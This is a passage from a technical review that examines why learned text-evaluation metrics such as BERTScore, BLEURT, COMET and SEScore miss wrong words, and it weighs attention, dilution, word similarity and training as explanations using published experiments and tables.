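| Wrong aspect, such as "is being" for "has been" | major | 0.099 |
| Punctuation split off from words | minor | 0.26 |
| Whole sentence in lower case | minor | 0.33 |

If a metric averages over words and every word counts equally, destroying one word out of 20 lowers the score by a twentieth, for a z of 0.05. BERTScore's ratios for wrong numbers and genders are close to that, so averaging alone could explain them. Lowercasing a sentence or splitting off its punctuation changes several tokens at once, which may be why these harmless changes lower the score more. The 0.05 figure is only a rough estimate because it ignores that one word can be several tokens.

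However, a metric can show a small drop without averaging. The ratio for a wrong number was between 0.0038 and 0.07 across all the learned metrics, including BLEURT. Low attention is a more plausible explanation for BLEURT because its score comes only from the marker token's vector. The lowest ratio is less than a tenth of the 0.05 that averaging predicts, so the metric with that ratio must have another problem.

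A result on negation provides a different kind of evidence for dilution. In *Pre-trained language models evaluating themselves*, Koch, Aßenmacher and Heumann (2022) scored damaged copies of news texts against the originals, using 2,000 texts for most metrics and 50 for two slow ones. When they negated the sentences, the trained metric NUBIA gave an average score of 0.65 and BLEURT gave 0.77. All the other metrics, including BERTScore and BLEU, averaged between 0.81 and 0.86.

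BLEU contains no neural network, so attention weights can't explain why its score stayed about as high as BERTScore's after negation. A score that adds up matches over a long text will fall only a little when a few words change, even if those words reverse the meaning. Koch and colleagues caution that they had no human ratings to show how far the scores should have fallen. They also used an experimental tool that may have negated only part of a long news sentence.

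Deleting words had larger effects. As Koch and colleagues removed more words, BLEU and BERTScore fell almost to zero. BLEURT fell no lower than 0.14, and NUBIA rose from 0.24 to 0.36 when only a few words were left. NUBIA's rise suggests that a trained network can behave erratically on texts unlike its training data. Dilution can't explain the rise, because the texts had lost nearly all their words.

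Sometimes the scoring formula cancels out the effect of an error. He et al. found that cutting off the end of a summary lowered BERTScore's recall but raised its precision, so the F1 score did not fall. They suspect that the early parts of different summaries of the same article overlap more than the later parts do.

### Is the new word too similar to the old one?

Dilution affects every one-word change in a text about equally, so it can't explain why some replacements change a metric's score much more than others. A likely reason is that some new words have vectors close to the old word's vector. In the single-head formula, close values keep the content part of the change small even where attention is high.

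Two kinds of damage in *DEMETR* are comparable because each changes a single word and counts as a major error. One replaces a word with a term that is too general, such as "building" for "church", and the other leaves a word in the source language. The table shows how often each metric gave the damaged version a lower score. COMET-QE is a version of COMET that uses the source but no reference.

| Metric | Too general a word | Untranslated word |
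|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| BLEURT | 92.7% | 99.1% |
| COMET | 91.2% | 99.2% |
| COMET-QE | 78.1% | 98.3% |

All four metrics missed the general term more often than the untranslated word, as the similarity explanation predicts. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two tests replaced different words. An untranslated word also keeps its meaning, so the metrics may have reacted to how odd a Polish word looks in an English sentence.

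He et al. searched for replacements that BERTScore would miss. Their program tried deleting each word or replacing it with one of 16 candidates, eight that RoBERTa predicted for the gap and eight whose vectors were closest to the original word's. It kept whichever change left BERTScore highest. Changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" raised the score by 0.28 percent, and changing "He" to "They" in another sentence raised it by 0.17 percent. Several other metrics fell considerably on the altered texts, which suggests that the texts had become worse.

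BERTScore can completely miss a wrong number when the new word has an embedding close to the old one's. But the search picked out the worst cases. When He and colleagues applied such changes as general rules across the dataset, such as switching pronouns, BERTScore did not miss them overall. So word similarity is only part of the explanation, and the effect also depends on the sentence.

*REBEAL* provides the strongest hint that vector similarity matters more than the amount of changed text. It leaves the translation alone and corrupts the reference. Replacing the whole reference with a translation into a third language lowered the translation's score from MetricX-24-XXL, a recent learned metric from Google, by 0.78 points on average. Replacing the reference with a neighbouring sentence in the right language lowered the score by 7.11 points.

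In the first case, every word changed but the meaning stayed the same. *REBEAL* suggests that the multilingual networks inside these metrics cause the small drop, presumably because they give similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning. Low attention to particular words would be a strange explanation for the small drop, since every word changed.

A cleaner test would replace one word in a text with several alternatives, some close to the original in vector distance and some far from it. The original word's attention weight would be the same in every comparison, so it could not explain why some replacements lower the metric's score more than others. The new words could still receive different amounts of attention, which the researcher would have to measure.

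### What does the metric compare the text with?

A fluent replacement is wrong only relative to something else, usually the source or the reference. A metric that uses that text poorly can miss the error even if the new word strongly affects the metric's vectors.

COMET-QE is the clearest example. He et al. replaced words in translations one at a time with words that RoBERTa ranked among the ten likeliest at that position. The sentences stayed fluent, but their meaning drifted. When "A security service monitors the curfew" became "The security force enforced the laws", COMET-QE's score rose by 2.95 percent. On the German-English news data, COMET-QE, which doesn't use a reference translation, was the only metric that failed this test.

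Karpinska and colleagues gave COMET-QE translations of completely different sentences, and it scored them lower than the correct translations only about half the time, which is no better than chance. The metric evidently made little use of the source in this test, although it did give lower scores to translations with shuffled words. COMET encodes the source and the translation separately, which may make them harder to compare.

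But the lack of a reference can't fully explain the misses. PRISM-QE, which also works without one, scored the damaged version lower in 97.6 percent of all *DEMETR* cases, compared with 85.2 percent for COMET-QE. PRISM-QE scores a translation using a neural translation model, so a link between source and translation is built into the method.

Metrics that do use a reference can rely on it too much. *REBEAL* tests this with 705 text segments in each of three language pairs, from English into German, Chinese and Korean. It counts a violation when a translation scores higher against the corrupted reference than against the clean one. The name tests use only segments in which a program found at least one name. The last two columns show results for the one-third of those segments with the fewest names and the one-third with the most.

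| Metric | Negated reference | Swapped names | Fewest names | Most names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 5% | 95% | 98% | 92% |
| UniTE | 2% | 65% | 77% | 39% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 7% | 27% | 38% | 9% |
| MetricX-24-XXL | 4% | 23% | 30% | 12% |

*REBEAL* treats the group with the fewest names as the case where a single name is mismatched. xCOMET-XXL missed the mismatch in 38 percent of these segments, and MetricX-24-XXL missed it in 30 percent. The paper describes this case as the most realistic because 87 percent of the human references with a marked name error contain exactly one such error.

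These figures need careful interpretation because only the reference changes, not the translation. A perfect metric could check the source, see that the translation has the right name, and give it the same score with either reference, so a score that barely moves may be correct. If the remaining movement were random, the score would rise about half the time. In the group with the fewest names, xCOMET-XXL's average score fell by only 0.015 with the corrupted reference, so a rate of 38 percent is not surprising. In a word-replacement test, where the error is in the translation, an equally small drop would be a clear failure.

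The corrupted references also seem to differ from the clean ones in more than their names. chrF, which measures shared character sequences on a scale of 0 to 100, rose by 43 points on average when the names were swapped. Changing only the names shouldn't make a reference much more similar to a translation. In the one example of a name swap from the benchmark itself, the clean German sentence contains no name, and the corrupted version rewords most of it.

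If the rewording brought many references closer to the translations, it would have raised the scores and hidden the effect of the wrong names. The 95 percent for BERTScore is probably largely due to this. The figures for xCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24-XXL may also be too high, and measuring by how much would require a new test that changes only the names.

*REBEAL* also includes a small test with natural errors. It scored one human translation into German against another, which served as the reference, and kept 288 segments in which the scored translation had no marked errors. xCOMET-XXL's correlation with human ratings was 0.32 where the reference was also clean and 0.25 where it had errors. The correlation for a related metric that uses no reference fell by the same amount, from 0.34 to 0.27. The drop therefore probably comes from harder sentences, and xCOMET-XXL doesn't seem to have relied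 too heavily on the flawed references.

The paper nevertheless concludes that metrics fail on names because of "what metrics attend to", not because of what their networks can represent. Its evidence is an experiment in which the language model Qwen3.5-27B translated the same sentences with a reference in its prompt. Swapping names in the reference moved the model's translation away from the clean reference by only 1.4 points on an edit-distance scale, while the other corruptions moved it by 23 to 25.

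This result is little evidence about attention in the metrics, because the experiment did not measure attention weights and Qwen3.5-27B is not the network inside xCOMET-XXL or MetricX-24-XXL. A translation model can also ignore a wrong name in the reference by translating from the source, whereas a metric has to score how well several texts agree. *REBEAL*'s phrase is best read as a figure of speech for what affects the score.

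### Language models that answer questions about a text

Some metrics are based on a language model's answer to a question about a text's quality. UniEval, an early example, gives the model T5 a question such as "Is this a coherent summary?" and computes the score from the probability of the answer "Yes". It does this for four qualities and averages the results. He et al. tested it on texts that contained no summary, only statements that the text was good. A changed word could then affect the score for a reason unrelated to the article.

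| Text in place of the summary | Overall | Consistency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human summary | 0.864 | 0.859 | 0.781 |
| Claims to be coherent, consistent and relevant | 0.905 | 0.857 | 0.900 |
| Denies being coherent, consistent or relevant | 0.813 | 0.611 | 0.862 |
| Human summary of a different article | 0.563 | 0.044 | 0.704 |

The boastful text scored higher than the real summary. Changing a few words to turn the boastful text's claims into denials lowered its consistency score by 0.246 but its relevance score by only 0.038. Because the effect of these words depended so much on the question, a single figure for the attention they receive could not explain both drops.

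The text full of denials also scored far above a real summary of the wrong article. The boastful wording raised UniEval's score, so the words "coherent" and "relevant" did affect the result. He et al. suggest that T5 tends to produce an answer consistent with the text before it. Here a bad text gets a high score because some of its words have too much influence, which is the reverse of the low-attention explanation.

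### Can the rest of the text make up for the error?

Redundancy could explain a small drop in score if other words supplied the same information as the replaced word. Determiners such as "the" fit this explanation. Readers can usually guess a missing "the" from the context, and when Koch and colleagues deleted determiners, most of the learned metrics fell less than BLEU did. Deleting nouns, verbs or adjectives produced no common pattern across the metrics.

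Redundancy explains the results for numbers poorly. A year or a quantity usually appears only once in a sentence of 15 to 25 words, so the rest of the sentence can't supply it. Yet in *DEMETR*, a wrong number was among the errors that reduced scores the least. Changing a sentence to lower case loses almost no information, but it reduced BERTScore more than seven times as much as a wrong number did. If redundancy were the main reason for small drops, the wrong number should have caused the larger drop.

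Redundancy could still contribute to missed errors in longer texts. A researcher could test this by placing the same wrong number in two versions of a text, only one of which repeats the correct figure elsewhere. The repeated figure preserves the correct information, which could make a metric more likely to miss the error, but it also creates a contradiction that a good metric should penalise. The test would also need to record attention to the wrong number, since it might differ between the versions.

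### Does training make a metric sensitive to wrong words?

The difference between RoBERTa and ELECTRA is the best hint in the MAUVE results that training matters. Both models process text in both directions, but RoBERTa learned to fill in hidden words, while ELECTRA learned to decide whether another network had replaced each token. Shuffling ten tokens in the middle of the texts lowered MAUVE's score by 38 percent with RoBERTa and by 83 percent with ELECTRA. He and colleagues also switched whole sentences around, and only the ELECTRA version passed that test.

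He et al. suspect that ELECTRA's training made it sensitive to errors, which is plausible. But they plotted attention only for GPT-2 and RoBERTa, so ELECTRA may also distribute its attention differently. Both explanations could be true, because training might make ELECTRA sensitive to errors by changing its attention.

A drawback of the greater sensitivity was that MAUVE with ELECTRA reacted more drastically than other metrics to missing articles and prepositions, which are minor errors. Still, its rankings agreed better with human judgement. When people compared texts from eight machine sources and human writers for how sensible they were, the rank correlation with MAUVE was 0.976 for ELECTRA and 0.881 for each of the other two models.

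Training on human ratings may not teach a metric about single words very well. A rating covers a whole translation, and bad translations usually have several problems. If the training data contain few translations that are perfect except for one wrong year, training does little to make the network lower the score sharply for a wrong year.

The available comparisons support this only loosely. In tests by Koch and colleagues, BLEURT and NUBIA, which were trained to evaluate text, were more sensitive to negation than the untrained metrics. In *REBEAL*, the violation rate for swapped names was 65 percent for UniTE and 27 percent for xCOMET-XXL, whose training included marked errors. But xCOMET-XXL is also a much larger network, and the problem with the corrupted references affects both figures.

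Training a metric on ratings that count serious errors more heavily does not ensure that the metric will do the same. The version of COMET-QE tested in *DEMETR* was trained on expert ratings of this kind, yet negating a sentence lowered its score on average by only 16% of the drop for an empty translation, compared with 41% for swapping two neighbouring words. A more direct approach is to train the metric on pairs of texts that differ only in the replaced words.

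## What does a metric learn from training on replaced words?

Training on replaced words can make a metric far more sensitive to them. Retraining COMET on translations with altered numbers and names increased the average score drop for a wrong number about tenfold. What a metric learns depends heavily on which errors its training data contain and how strongly the labels penalise them. Low attention to the replaced words could also weaken the training signal, but the work on these metrics did not separate this effect from those of the training errors and labels.

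### What BLEURT's labels teach

To pretrain BLEURT, Sellam and colleagues altered 1.8 million Wikipedia passages. They had BERT fill gaps, translated passages into another language and back, and dropped random words. BLEURT then learned to use the marker token's vector to predict nine signals for each pair of original and altered text. Three signals were the pair's scores from BLEU, ROUGE (which also measures word overlap) and BERTScore. Four measured how probable one text was as a round-trip translation of the other. One came from an entailment classifier, and the last recorded whether the change came from round-trip translation or from filled gaps.

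A metric can learn little from some of these labels about how serious a wrong word is. In the earlier example of a 20-token text, one replaced word lowered BERTScore by 0.01. A network that predicts no drop has a squared error of only 0.0001 on that label, so the training signal is weak whatever attention the word receives. BLEU falls further, from 1 to about 0.86 for a word in the middle of the text, but it falls by the same amount for a synonym as for a word that reverses the meaning. The entailment label is the clearest exception, because "Prices rose" contradicts "Prices fell" and "Prices dropped" does not.

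On translations from 2017, pretraining on these signals raised the average Kendall correlation with human ratings from 0.598 to 0.625 for the large version of BLEURT and from 0.568 to 0.610 for the small one. On the 2018 data, the gains were about 0.01. These gains combine the effects of all three kinds of alteration, so they don't show how much the replaced words contributed.

*MISMATCH* (2023) trains a metric on types of error rather than other metrics' scores. It reports that its metric, trained on about 160,000 synthetic examples, has higher correlations than BLEURT for every language pair in the 2018 and 2019 tests, and it attributes the improvement to better labels. However, the labels may not be the only reason, because its network also takes scores from automatic metrics as input and BLEURT's does not.

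### Telling clean text from damaged text

*UNION* (Guan and Huang, 2020) trained BERT to score stories without a reference. The metric computes the probability that a person wrote the story, again from the marker token's vector. The negative examples were human stories damaged by repeating text, reordering sentences, adding or removing negations, and substituting words or sentences. Word substitution replaced 15 percent of a story's keywords, each with an antonym if a database listed one and otherwise with a random keyword of the same word class. In one example, "Ken felt good and energetic" became "Ken felt bad and energetic".

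Guan and Huang then retrained the metric with one type of damage left out. Without substitutions, its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.369 to 0.312 over all 400 test stories. It fell from 0.514 to 0.419 on a set that mixed incoherent stories with reasonable ones, but hardly changed on a set with repetitive stories. The network had apparently learned something fairly specific from the substitutions. However, the set with incoherent stories had only 57 stories in total, and they left out word and sentence substitutions together.

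UNION's second training task is more relevant to attention. Besides classifying the whole story, BERT had to predict the original word at every position. Without this task, the correlation fell from 0.369 to 0.310. The task's training signal starts at the replaced word's own position and can reach the word's vector through the residual connection, so it doesn't depend on the marker token attending to the word. If low attention from the marker weakens the training signal from classification, the second task should help, as it did. But more detailed labels could help for other reasons, and Guan and Huang did not measure attention.

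The chatbot metric MaUdE (unrelated to MAUVE) shows how narrow the learning can be. *Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2020) trained it to separate the right reply in a conversation from wrong ones. Some wrong replies were the right reply with its words shuffled, dropped or repeated. Others were well-formed sentences that did not belong in the conversation. The table shows how far scores fell, on average, from the right reply's score after training on both kinds or only one.

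| Reply being scored | Trained on both kinds | Only on damaged replies | Only on misplaced replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words shuffled | 0.726 | 0.928 | 0.209 |
| Words dropped | 0.300 | 0.584 | 0.059 |
| Words repeated | 0.872 | 0.981 | 0.349 |
| Reply from another conversation | 0.287 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

After training only on damaged replies, the metric gave a reply from another conversation almost the same score as the right one. Nearly every word differs between the two, so low attention to particular words probably isn't the reason. The network never had to compare a reply with the conversation during training. Training on both damaged replies and replies from other conversations roughly halved the drop in score for missing words, so adding one type of error can reduce sensitivity to another.

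None of MaUdE's training examples had single words replaced, so the result is only a warning that a metric may miss replaced words because it was never trained on them.

### SEScore's synthetic errors

SEScore is a metric that Xu, Tuan and colleagues (2022), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, trained on synthetic errors with a severity label for each. Their program makes a training example from a correct sentence as follows:

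1. Choose an edit at random: insert, delete, replace or swap.
2. Make the edit. For an insertion or replacement, a language model fills the gap with a token or a short phrase. A deletion removes a short span, and a swap exchanges two nearby words.
3. Run an entailment classifier on the sentence before and after the edit. If each version entails the other with a probability of at least 0.9, the edit costs 1 point. Otherwise it costs 5.
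4. Repeat for up to five edits that don't overlap, and add up the costs to get a target between 0 and −25.

If the program changes "Prices fell sharply" to "Prices rose sharply", the classifier should classify this as a contradiction, and the target becomes −5. Changing "fell" to "dropped" should lower the target by 1 point, although a good metric shouldn't penalise that change.

Xu and colleagues trained SEScore on 120,000 English and 120,000 German news sentences. They used some human ratings to choose settings, but none for training. Like COMET, SEScore encodes the two texts separately and averages each text's token vectors. The table gives Kendall correlations with expert ratings of translations.

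| Metric | English to German, 2020 | English to German, 2021 | Chinese to English, 2020 | Chinese to English, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on synthetic errors | 0.129 | 0.004 | 0.180 | 0.044 |
| SEScore with every error costing 1 point | 0.249 | 0.103 | 0.234 | 0.097 |
| SEScore | 0.273 | 0.139 | 0.261 | 0.108 |
| COMET | 0.283 | 0.103 | 0.256 | 0.114 |

SEScore did about as well as COMET, which was trained on human ratings. Most of SEScore's improvement came from the synthetic errors, and the severity labels added less. When Xu and colleagues trained separate versions on one type of edit each, replacements and deletions were among the most useful and insertions the least. They suspect this is because language models mostly insert harmless words. SEScore also agreed less with annotators on long texts. Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to the surrounding context softening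 each error, so training on errors evidently did not remove the problem of dilution.

### Random and plausible replacements

The choice of replacement word affects what a network has to learn. A random word, as in "Prices cello sharply", is easy to detect because it doesn't fit its neighbours. ELECTRA's replaced-token task instead uses plausible words from a small language model. A replacement such as "rose" in "Prices rose sharply" leaves a normal sentence, so only the wider text could reveal the change. Training on plausible replacements therefore rewards the network for using more of the context.

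Each token in ELECTRA's task has its own label, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through a marker token. But the labels only record whether a word is original, so a harmless synonym and a word that reverses the meaning both count as replaced. A metric still needs other training to distinguish them.

Plausible wrong words can also have a strong effect on how a network processes the text after them. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, replaced about 10 percent of the tokens in the training text of language models that predict the next token. They used either random tokens or tokens that another language model considered likely at that point. A GPT-2 model trained on clean text found the random tokens much harder to predict, with an average loss of 17.4, compared with 6.6 for the likely tokens and 4.0 for the originals. (The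 loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability.)

A language model has to predict each token and then use it as context for later ones. Yuan and colleagues placed wrong tokens in only one of these roles at a time and measured how much worse the trained model became at predicting clean text. Random wrong tokens did more damage than likely ones when the model had to predict them, but less when they served only as context. The differences in loss were small (0.04 to 0.09), but they had the same direction in GPT-2, SmolLM2 and Qwen3.

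They found a similar effect in models that had already finished training. Replacing 32 consecutive tokens with random ones raised GPT-2's loss on the next original token by 6.4, while replacing them with fluent generated text raised it by 8.7 to 9.6. So transformers can make substantial use of fluent wrong words. However, these tests replaced long passages in the input to generative models, and a single wrong word may affect a metric differently.

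The difference may arise because random tokens are easy to recognise, so a network can learn to discount them. Yuan and colleagues tested something close to this by adding a learned signal to the vectors of the likely but wrong tokens to mark them as unreliable. This removed about 40 percent of the damage. Leaving out the training loss at the same positions, without adding the signal, removed none.

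The model must have learned to use the marked tokens differently, but Yuan and colleagues did not measure whether it did so by giving them less attention. If it did, low attention to a wrong word would be a sign that the network had detected the error, not that it had missed it, as the low-attention explanation assumes.

### Retraining COMET on wrong numbers and names

In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich exposed COMET's weakness by using it to choose translations. They had a translation system produce 100 candidates for each sentence, used COMET to score each candidate against the others, and kept the one with the highest average score. If a metric misses some type of error, the chosen translations should contain many such errors. For one sentence about a musician leaving a band in 1970, the chosen translation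 gave the year as 1980.

They tested this on about 1,000 sentences in each direction between German and English and checked the mismatched numbers by hand. About 4.5 percent of numbers were wrong in translations selected with BLEU or chrF++ (a variant of chrF), compared with 7.2 percent for a 2020 version of COMET and 16.6 percent for a 2021 version trained on expert ratings.

They then altered single words in human translations and measured how far the average score against the 100 candidates fell. For the 2020 version, the average drop was 0.037 for numbers, 0.068 for names and 0.232 for ordinary nouns. This comparison is partly unfair, because an extra letter turns a noun into a misspelling while an extra digit makes another valid number. But the gap remained when they replaced whole words. For German to English, the drops were 0.064 for numbers, 0.122 for names and 0.320 for nouns.

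Amrhein and Sennrich thought COMET's training data might contain too few errors in numbers and names. They altered a number or name in about 61,000 translations and subtracted a fixed penalty from each human rating. They added these examples to the roughly 640,000 originals and retrained COMET with penalties of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations. The last column shows the drop for altered numbers in machine translations when COMET compared them with two human translations instead of the 100 candidates.

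| Version of COMET | Numbers | Names | Nouns | Numbers, against human translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.037 | 0.068 | 0.232 | 0.068 |
| Penalty of 0.2 | 0.047 | 0.069 | 0.219 | 0.090 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.198 | 0.279 | 0.377 |
| Penalty of 0.8 | 0.393 | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.657 |

With the largest penalty, replaced numbers and names lowered the score slightly more than replaced nouns did. COMET's agreement with human rankings of translation systems stayed almost the same. COMET could therefore learn from errors that had barely affected its score before, if the penalty was large enough.

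Training on replaced words only partly fixed the problem. Changing one digit still lowered COMET's score less than changing one letter in a noun. In every comparison, choosing translations with at least one of BLEU and chrF++ preserved numbers and names better than choosing them with the retrained COMET. Adding more synthetic data did not help, and the benefit shrank once synthetic examples made up more than about 10 percent of the data.

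Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that XLM-R learns very similar vectors for different numbers and rare names during its original training, and that further training has trouble separating them. Their settings may also have limited how much further training helped, because they kept XLM-R's input vectors fixed and trained its layers in only one of two passes through the data.

The last column of the table suggests that COMET learned much of the penalty in its training labels. When it compared translations with human references, as in training, a wrong number lowered the score by 82 percent of the 0.8 penalty. The drop was only 49 percent of the penalty when it compared them with the machine-made candidates, so part of the remaining weakness came from using the metric in a way its training did not cover.

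None of this is a strong test of the low-attention explanation. COMET averages the token vectors, so a wrong number can affect the score and receive a training signal even without attention from other words. A metric that depends on the marker token, such as BLEURT, would be a better test.

Later metrics such as xCOMET also learned from marked errors, some of them synthetic, but the earlier comparison with UniTE doesn't isolate the effect of that training.

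### Attention as a result of training

A network can learn to attend to errors without being told where they are. In *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors*, Yin, Long and colleagues (2020) took 10,000 sentences for each of eight types of grammatical error and inserted errors into half of them. They kept BERT, RoBERTa and ELMo (an older recurrent model) fixed, and used the vectors from one layer at a time to train a small attention layer and classifier to predict only whether a sentence was correct. They then checked whether the error was among the two words with the most attention.

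| Model | Correct classification, input vectors | Correct classification, best layer | Error in top two, input vectors | Error in top two, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 64.7% | 87.8% | 48.6% | 79.3% |
| RoBERTa | 66.0% | 90.4% | 53.4% | 80.3% |
| ELMo | 65.8% | 84.3% | 18.7% | 63.3% |

The added attention layer had the same design and labels whichever vectors it received, but it found far more errors when those vectors already contained information from the surrounding words. Here, low attention to an error largely resulted from the error being hard to recognise. Someone who looked only at the finished classifier might have concluded instead that the low attention caused the poor detection.

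BERT's heads also attended to some errors without this extra training. For errors in prepositions and subject-verb agreement, the best of its 144 heads gave the error one of their two highest attention weights 50 to 60 percent of the time. These heads were chosen after the results were known, so the figure is higher than it would be for a typical head. The middle layers did best, as they had when the trained classifier judged whether sentences were correct.

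Errors often had most of their effect on words that depend on them grammatically. When "this group" became "these group", BERT's probability for "group" fell by 0.41, while the probabilities of the other nearby words fell by less than 0.1. Averaging attention over all positions could miss such a narrow effect. Grammatical errors are easier to recognise than fluent wrong words, so these results may not hold for a change like "fell" to "rose".

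### Does low attention slow down learning?

In the single-head calculation, the training signal for a replaced word was proportional to its attention weight. Low attention doesn't necessarily make learning slow, however. Xu and colleagues and Amrhein and Sennrich both trained with Adam, a common method that divides each parameter's updates by the recent size of its gradients. If low attention made every gradient ten times smaller, the updates would stay about the same size. Low attention should therefore matter mainly when the training data also contain errors with much stronger signals, which would dominate the updates.

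Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT with a penalty that kept attention on the necessary words close to zero, and it still learned its tasks almost perfectly. This contradicts any strict version of the claim, though the tasks were easy and the penalty may not have covered every layer.

A test of whether attention explains missed corruptions has to measure attention before training. If a metric learns to recognise some corruptions and therefore starts attending to them, its final attention weights will correlate with its sensitivity even if the initial weights made no difference. Recording attention and sensitivity throughout training would help, because a rise in attention could not have caused a rise in sensitivity that came before it.

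One experiment would build two training sets from the same clean texts. Before training, the replacement words would receive little attention from the marker token in the first set and a lot in the second. Replacements would have to match across the sets in word class, frequency, severity and distance from the original word's vector. If the metric learns less about the same held-out errors from the first set, initial attention predicts learning, but an unmatched property of the words could still be the cause.

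To isolate the effect of attention, researchers would train a metric twice on the same corrupted texts and labels, holding the marker token's attention weights on the replaced words low in every layer in one run and high in the other. They would have to do the same for the original words in the clean texts, or the network could use the altered attention itself to tell clean texts from corrupted ones. The BLEURT, UNION, MaUdE and SEScore papers compare types of corruption, labels or training tasks, but none of them varies attention in this way.

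After training, the researchers would remove the restriction, briefly train both metrics on the same additional data so that they adjust to normal attention, and compare how much their scores drop on new errors. A clearly smaller drop after the low-attention run would support the training form of the explanation. If both metrics learned equally well, low attention did not prevent learning. Weak labels or similar word vectors would be more likely causes if both learned little.

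## Does correcting the attention repair the effect of a corrupted word?

Giving a language model the attention weights from a clean prompt does not repair the damage from misspelled words, and usually makes its answers worse. Zhu and colleagues found this in three of the four models they tested, and the fourth showed a similar tendency. Restoring both the attention and the words' vectors recovered about half or more of the lost accuracy in three models. No paper found so far has tried this with a learned metric.

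### Restoring attention, content or both

Most of the misspellings came from swapping adjacent letters, as in "porblem". When 30 percent of the words were misspelled this way, the misspelled words received 0.299 of all attention in Gemma-2-9B and 0.211 in Mistral-7B, between the figures for Qwen3.5-9B (0.527) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.172) mentioned earlier. The Llama figure is hardly excessive for 30 percent of the words, although an attention sink probably takes up part of the total attention.

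The low-attention explanation is about the opposite case, in which a wrong word gets too little attention. The experiment is still relevant because it changes attention directly, as any test of the explanation's strongest prediction must.

Zhu and colleagues ran it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with 10 percent of the words misspelled and 100 problems per model:

1. Run the clean prompt and save the match scores of every attention head.
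2. Align the tokens of the two prompts, so that each fragment of "porblem" has "problem" as its counterpart.
3. For clean attention, run the misspelled prompt with the saved match scores in place of its own, and recompute the softmax.
4. For clean content, give each misspelled token the starting vector of its clean counterpart.
5. For both, combine steps 3 and 4.

Step 3 needs a correction for split words. If one clean token corresponds to K fragments, copying its match score s to each fragment would count the token K times. Subtracting log K from each copy prevents this, because K × exp(s − log K) = exp(s). In a check, the corrected method lowered the attention on misspelled fragments from 0.121 to 0.089, close to the clean run's 0.079. Without the correction, the attention rose to 0.145.

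The outcome is the share of the lost accuracy that each change recovered:

recovery = (accuracy after the change − accuracy with misspellings) / (clean accuracy − accuracy with misspellings)

A recovery of 100 percent means a full repair, and a negative recovery means the change did further harm. Brackets show 95 percent intervals.

| | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost, in points | 34 | 24 | 22 | 14 |
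| Clean attention | −41% (−88 to −8) | −25% (−87 to +10) | −59% (−164 to −3) | −164% (−625 to −64) |
| Clean content | +56% (+24 to +88) | +25% (−8 to +56) | −27% (−100 to +15) | +21% (−100 to +83) |
| Both | +71% (+41 to +103) | +54% (+17 to +94) | +45% (+9 to +79) | −50% (−300 to +18) |

Misspellings reduced Llama's correct answers by 34 out of 100, and clean attention alone reduced them by about 14 more. Qwen's percentages look extreme partly because its loss was only 14 points, so a difference of a few answers is a large share of that loss.

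Adding clean attention to clean content gained about 5 answers in Llama, 7 in Mistral and 16 in Gemma, and lost about 10 in Qwen. These differences come from subtracting figures in the table, and the paper gives no intervals for them. I think the Gemma figure is a fair sign that attention can matter a good deal when the vectors are intact, but the Llama and Mistral figures are too small to tell.

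Zhu and colleagues put more weight on the interaction, which is the recovery from both changes together minus the sum of the recoveries from each change alone. It was positive in all four models, with intervals that exclude zero. But a positive interaction can simply mean that one of the changes was very harmful on its own. In Qwen, the interaction was +93 percent even though the model gave fewer correct answers with both changes than with neither.

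### Why would clean attention do harm?

If misspelled words did harm only by drawing attention away from other words, restoring the clean attention weights should have helped the real networks. It does help in the invented three-token head from earlier. Replacing the third word with one that had a higher match score raised the weight at that position from 0.013 to 0.422 and moved the output from 0.854 to −0.767. Restoring the old weights while keeping the new word's value brings the output to 0.814, a recovery of 98 percent. Restoring the old value while keeping the new weights brings it to 0.5, a recovery of 78 percent. The real networks therefore did not behave like a single head whose attention had been drawn away.

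One likely reason is that they need the extra attention to recover the original word. In a clean prompt, "problem" can be a single token. When a misspelling splits it into several tokens, some position has to combine them, and attention copied from the clean prompt contains no pattern for doing so.

Two studies of misspelled input fit this account. *Word Form Matters* (2025) measured how much attention the last token of a scrambled word gives to all of the word's tokens. This attention was already substantial in the first layer and followed much the same pattern with or without surrounding text. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) looked for heads that become more active when the input contains a typo. These heads drew broadly on the context instead of concentrating on particular tokens.

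Feed-forward networks also do part of the repair. Tsuji and colleagues asked models for the word that matches a definition, such as "a young swan", after inserting one random character into an important word of the definition. They then switched off the 0.5 percent of feed-forward units that responded most to such errors. The smallest Gemma 2 model's accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.73, while switching off random units left it at 0.87. Switching off the same error-responsive units also lowered accuracy on clean definitions, from 1.00 to 0.84, so they probably process word forms in general.

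Zhu and colleagues also tried a cruder remedy, weakening attention to tokens whose vectors lie far from the average. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell by up to 31 points. They conclude that the model uses the fragments to reconstruct the intended words. That is plausible, but the method doesn't check whether the tokens are misspelled, so it may also have weakened attention to other tokens that the model needed.

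The less interesting reason for the harm is that forcing attention can break a network. Restoring both attention and content should nearly recreate the clean run, yet it recovered only 45 to 71 percent of the lost accuracy in the three better cases. Supplying the exact clean tokens recovered all of it, as it must, because that is the clean prompt. The shortfall therefore measures how rough the intervention is. For instance, the restored prompt keeps its extra positions, with the same clean vector copied into several of them. Some of Qwen3.5-9B's layers also have no attention weights to restore.

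Zhu and colleagues checked that their code changes nothing when the prompt has no misspellings. The check rules out a programming error but not damage from foreign match scores. The paper also leaves unclear whether the network recomputed its attention from the clean vectors in the content-only version. If it did, that version restored some of the attention as well.

Such damage would be harder to notice in a metric than in a language model, because a low score from a broken metric can look like better error detection, whereas a broken language model gives clearly wrong answers.

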